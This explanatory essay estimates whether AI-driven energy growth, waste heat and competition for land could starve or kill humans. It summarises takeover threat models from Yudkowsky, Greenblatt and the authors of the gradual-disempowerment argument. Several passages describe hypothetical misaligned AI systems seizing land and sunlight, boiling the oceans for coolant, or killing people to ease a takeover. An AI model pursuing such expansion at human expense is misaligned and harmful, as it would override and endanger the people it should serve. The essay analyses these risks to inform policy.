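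The human body runs on about 100 watts, so the world's 8 billion people need about 0.8 terawatts (trillion watts) of food energy. About 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth, which reflects roughly 30 percent and absorbs the other 122,000 terawatts, about 150,000 times what people need as food.

Growing that food takes far more energy than people eat. Farmers grow crops on about 16 million square kilometers, a little more than a tenth of all land, and around 3,000 terawatts of sunlight fall on those fields. Grazing animals need even more land. An AI that left people only 0.8 terawatts of sunlight would have to make their food much more efficiently.

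Machines turn nearly all the energy they use into heat. People now use about 20 terawatts. After n doublings, the heat from this energy would equal

20 × 2ⁿ / 122,000

of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. The last column of the table shows how much land the same energy would take if it all came from solar farms that averaged 10 watts per square meter. Earth has about 149 million square kilometers of land.

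| Doublings | Energy use (terawatts) | Heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Solar farms (million square km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.02% | 2 |
| 3 | 160 | 0.1% | 16 |
| 6 | 1,280 | 1% | 128 |
| 10 | 20,480 | 17% | 2,048 |

Six doublings would bring the heat to about 1 percent of absorbed sunlight. If the climate responded to this heat as it does to greenhouse gases, the planet would eventually warm by about 2°C, on top of the warming from those gases. That would do a lot of damage, but most people could survive it. After ten doublings, the planet would warm by about 10°C even without the feedbacks that usually amplify warming, and much of today's farming would fail.

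The result doesn't depend much on the starting figure. After six doublings, the heat would be 0.9 percent of absorbed sunlight if people use 18 terawatts today, and 1.2 percent if they use 22. The speed of growth matters far more. At 2 percent a year, six doublings take about 210 years, which leaves time for laws and treaties. If an automated economy doubled its energy use every year, they would take six years. Data centers alone use about 0.06 terawatts and would need more than 14 doublings to produce as much heat.

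The heat column applies to nuclear power, fossil fuels, and sunlight collected in space and beamed down. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but they are limited by land. After three doublings, solar farms would cover as much land as all the world's cropland, though they could be built elsewhere. The Sahara alone could supply more than four times the energy people use today. After six doublings, solar farms would cover 86 percent of all land, and sparing cropland would mean giving up a substantial amount of energy.

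People drink about 9 cubic kilometers of water a year and withdraw about 4,000 from rivers, lakes and aquifers, mostly for farming. Cooling 1,280 terawatts of machines by evaporation would take about 17,000 cubic kilometers a year. Machines near a coast could use seawater instead. The evaporated water would return as rain, but often in a different place.

Oxygen is the least plausible item on Critch's list. The atmosphere holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes of it, and burning fossil fuels uses up about 37 billion tonnes a year. At that rate it would last more than 30,000 years, and the fuel would run out long before the oxygen did. To deplete it, machines would need some other process that removed oxygen on a huge scale, perhaps to stop it from corroding metal. Heat or a shortage of farmland would almost certainly threaten people first.

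Making most of the Earth unlivable wouldn't necessarily kill everyone. People live in many climates, and a few million of them could survive on a tiny part of today's farmland. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that an argument that humanity would go extinct has to explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail, and that evidence for one step doesn't establish the next. AI Impacts knows of no case in which destructive competition led to a disaster on that scale. This is only modestly reassuring, since no earlier economy could keep growing without people.

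### What it would cost to spare people

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) disputes the argument that an AI that didn't care about people would still leave them alone because they need so little. If a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it would have to give up about 1 part in 2.2 billion of its energy to leave a gap for Earth's sunlight. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be $77. Arnault doesn't send $77 to everybody who asks, and Yudkowsky argues that an AI would likewise need a reason to give up even a tiny amount.

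People might not be able to pay for the sunlight with their work. Comparative advantage implies that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but Yudkowsky points out that it doesn't imply that trading with people is worth more than taking what they live on. If a person could produce goods worth $10 a day on a plot of land, and machines could produce $1,000 a day there, the owner of the machines would gain more by taking the land than by trading with the person. Horses could still do useful work after people had cars, but that work was often worth less than their hay.

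Yudkowsky also gives a reason to expect that at least one AI would want all the sunlight. If a company built an AI that escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. If that company stopped, its competitors would keep building AIs. Competition between developers would therefore tend to produce ambitious systems even if most possible systems were easily satisfied.

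*To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that an AI would start out on Earth, where it could use the oceans as coolant and turn the planet's matter into probes. If it waited, it would lose time, and some galaxies would move permanently out of reach. Boiling away the oceans would take as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in nearly 700 years, but people would be in serious danger well before that.

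Living things also contain energy. The post *But why would the AI kill us?* mentions a rough calculation that burning all the living things on a square meter would release about ten times the energy that area receives from sunlight in a day. That is about right for an average piece of land. Altogether, life on Earth contains about as much energy as the planet receives from the Sun in a day and a half, or as people use in 30 years. That amount would be negligible to an AI that could surround the Sun with solar collectors, but it might be valuable to an AI with an economy the size of today's.

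These arguments assume that the AI is completely indifferent. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano argued that sparing people would take so few resources that even a very slight preference for them to live or die would decide the matter. An advanced civilization could also use less than a trillionth of its resources to keep people from causing it serious trouble.

Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research, estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. With such a delay, the AI would lose less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. It would lose more by preserving the whole Earth than by keeping people in shelters, but probably still less than a billionth. Greenblatt puts the chance that AI systems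 would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive at about 85 percent. A commenter on the post put it at 10 to 15 percent at most.

A billionth of everything reachable could still be several galaxies. An AI that always valued another galaxy as much as the last would leave them to people only if it cared about people at least as much as it cared about those galaxies. Caring slightly about people is enough only if the AI's other wishes become less pressing as it fulfills them, or if it specifically values a little variety.

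Greenblatt's estimate also changes a lot if AI systems are racing each other. A lone AI that waits a month loses only a tiny share of everything it will ever own, but an AI with rivals also falls behind them. If industry doubles every year, an AI that waits a month while its rivals don't ends up about 6 percent smaller than them. If it waits a year, it ends up half their size, which could make it lose a war. If all of them waited together, each would again lose less than a billionth of what it will ever own. Greenblatt lists such a race as one case where a slight preference for sparing people wouldn't save them, if the systems can't coordinate and sparing people would take a substantial share of each system's resources. The list also includes an extremely impatient AI and one that slightly prefers to spare people but never gets around to it.

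If misaligned AI systems take over, Greenblatt estimates a 15 percent chance that their industrial expansion would kill everyone. When Greenblatt includes other causes, such as killing people to make the takeover easier, the estimated chance of extinction rises to about 25 percent, and the expected death toll is about half of all people. Greenblatt calls these guesses speculative.

### When people are outbid

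People could go hungry even if AI systems never seized or ruined farmland. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence little by little, without any AI system plotting against them. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, customers and voters, and this need weakens as AI replaces human work. For example, a government that gets most of its taxes from AI companies has less need for healthy, educated workers. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could eventually outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials.

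This could happen through land prices. A hectare of solar farm that averages 10 watts per square meter produces about 876,000 kilowatt-hours a year, worth about $26,000 at 3 cents each. A hectare of wheat yields about 4 tonnes, worth perhaps $900. Before costs, the panels bring in nearly 30 times as much. Farmers don't all switch today because a small part of the world's land can supply all the electricity buyers need.

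If machines could use any amount of electricity at that price, farmers would keep growing wheat only if it became nearly 30 times as expensive. The grain to feed one person for a year would then cost about $1,400 instead of $50. People who owned shares in AI companies could easily pay that, but people who had lived on wages and could no longer find work might starve, even though the world had become much richer and nobody had broken a law. The higher price would transfer money from people who buy food to people who own land, so economists who looked only at total income might find no loss.

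*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the economic part of this argument unconvincing. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own capital that brought in a large income. As the post acknowledges, those owners would be a small fraction of humanity. Everyone else would depend on taxes or charity, though the amount they needed could be small compared with an automated economy. Even at $1,400 per person per year, grain for 8 billion people would cost about $11 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of what the world produces today. If the economy doubled three times, that would be little more than 1 percent of output.

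AI systems might also have their own reasons to respect human property. In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi suggests that people could live entirely on income from what they own, and that AI systems would leave that property alone because seizing it might disrupt capital markets the systems rely on too. This is more plausible if there are many AI systems, since a single one would have nobody to trade with. Competition could therefore protect people's property while driving up the price of their food. But Assadi's argument is weaker if AI systems can tell human property apart from their own and agree to seize only the human property.

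80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* lists other reasons for doubt, including that advanced AI could help people foresee and solve these problems. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI improves without interruption while people lose influence. If billions of people could no longer afford food, they might riot or vote for governments that shut the companies down, as long as they could still do either.

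Property rights could keep AI companies off a farmer's fields, but they wouldn't stop waste heat from making those fields too hot for crops. The farmer couldn't trace the damage to any one of a million machines, and each machine's owner would bear almost none of it. Governments would have to cap or tax the heat while they still had the power to enforce either measure.
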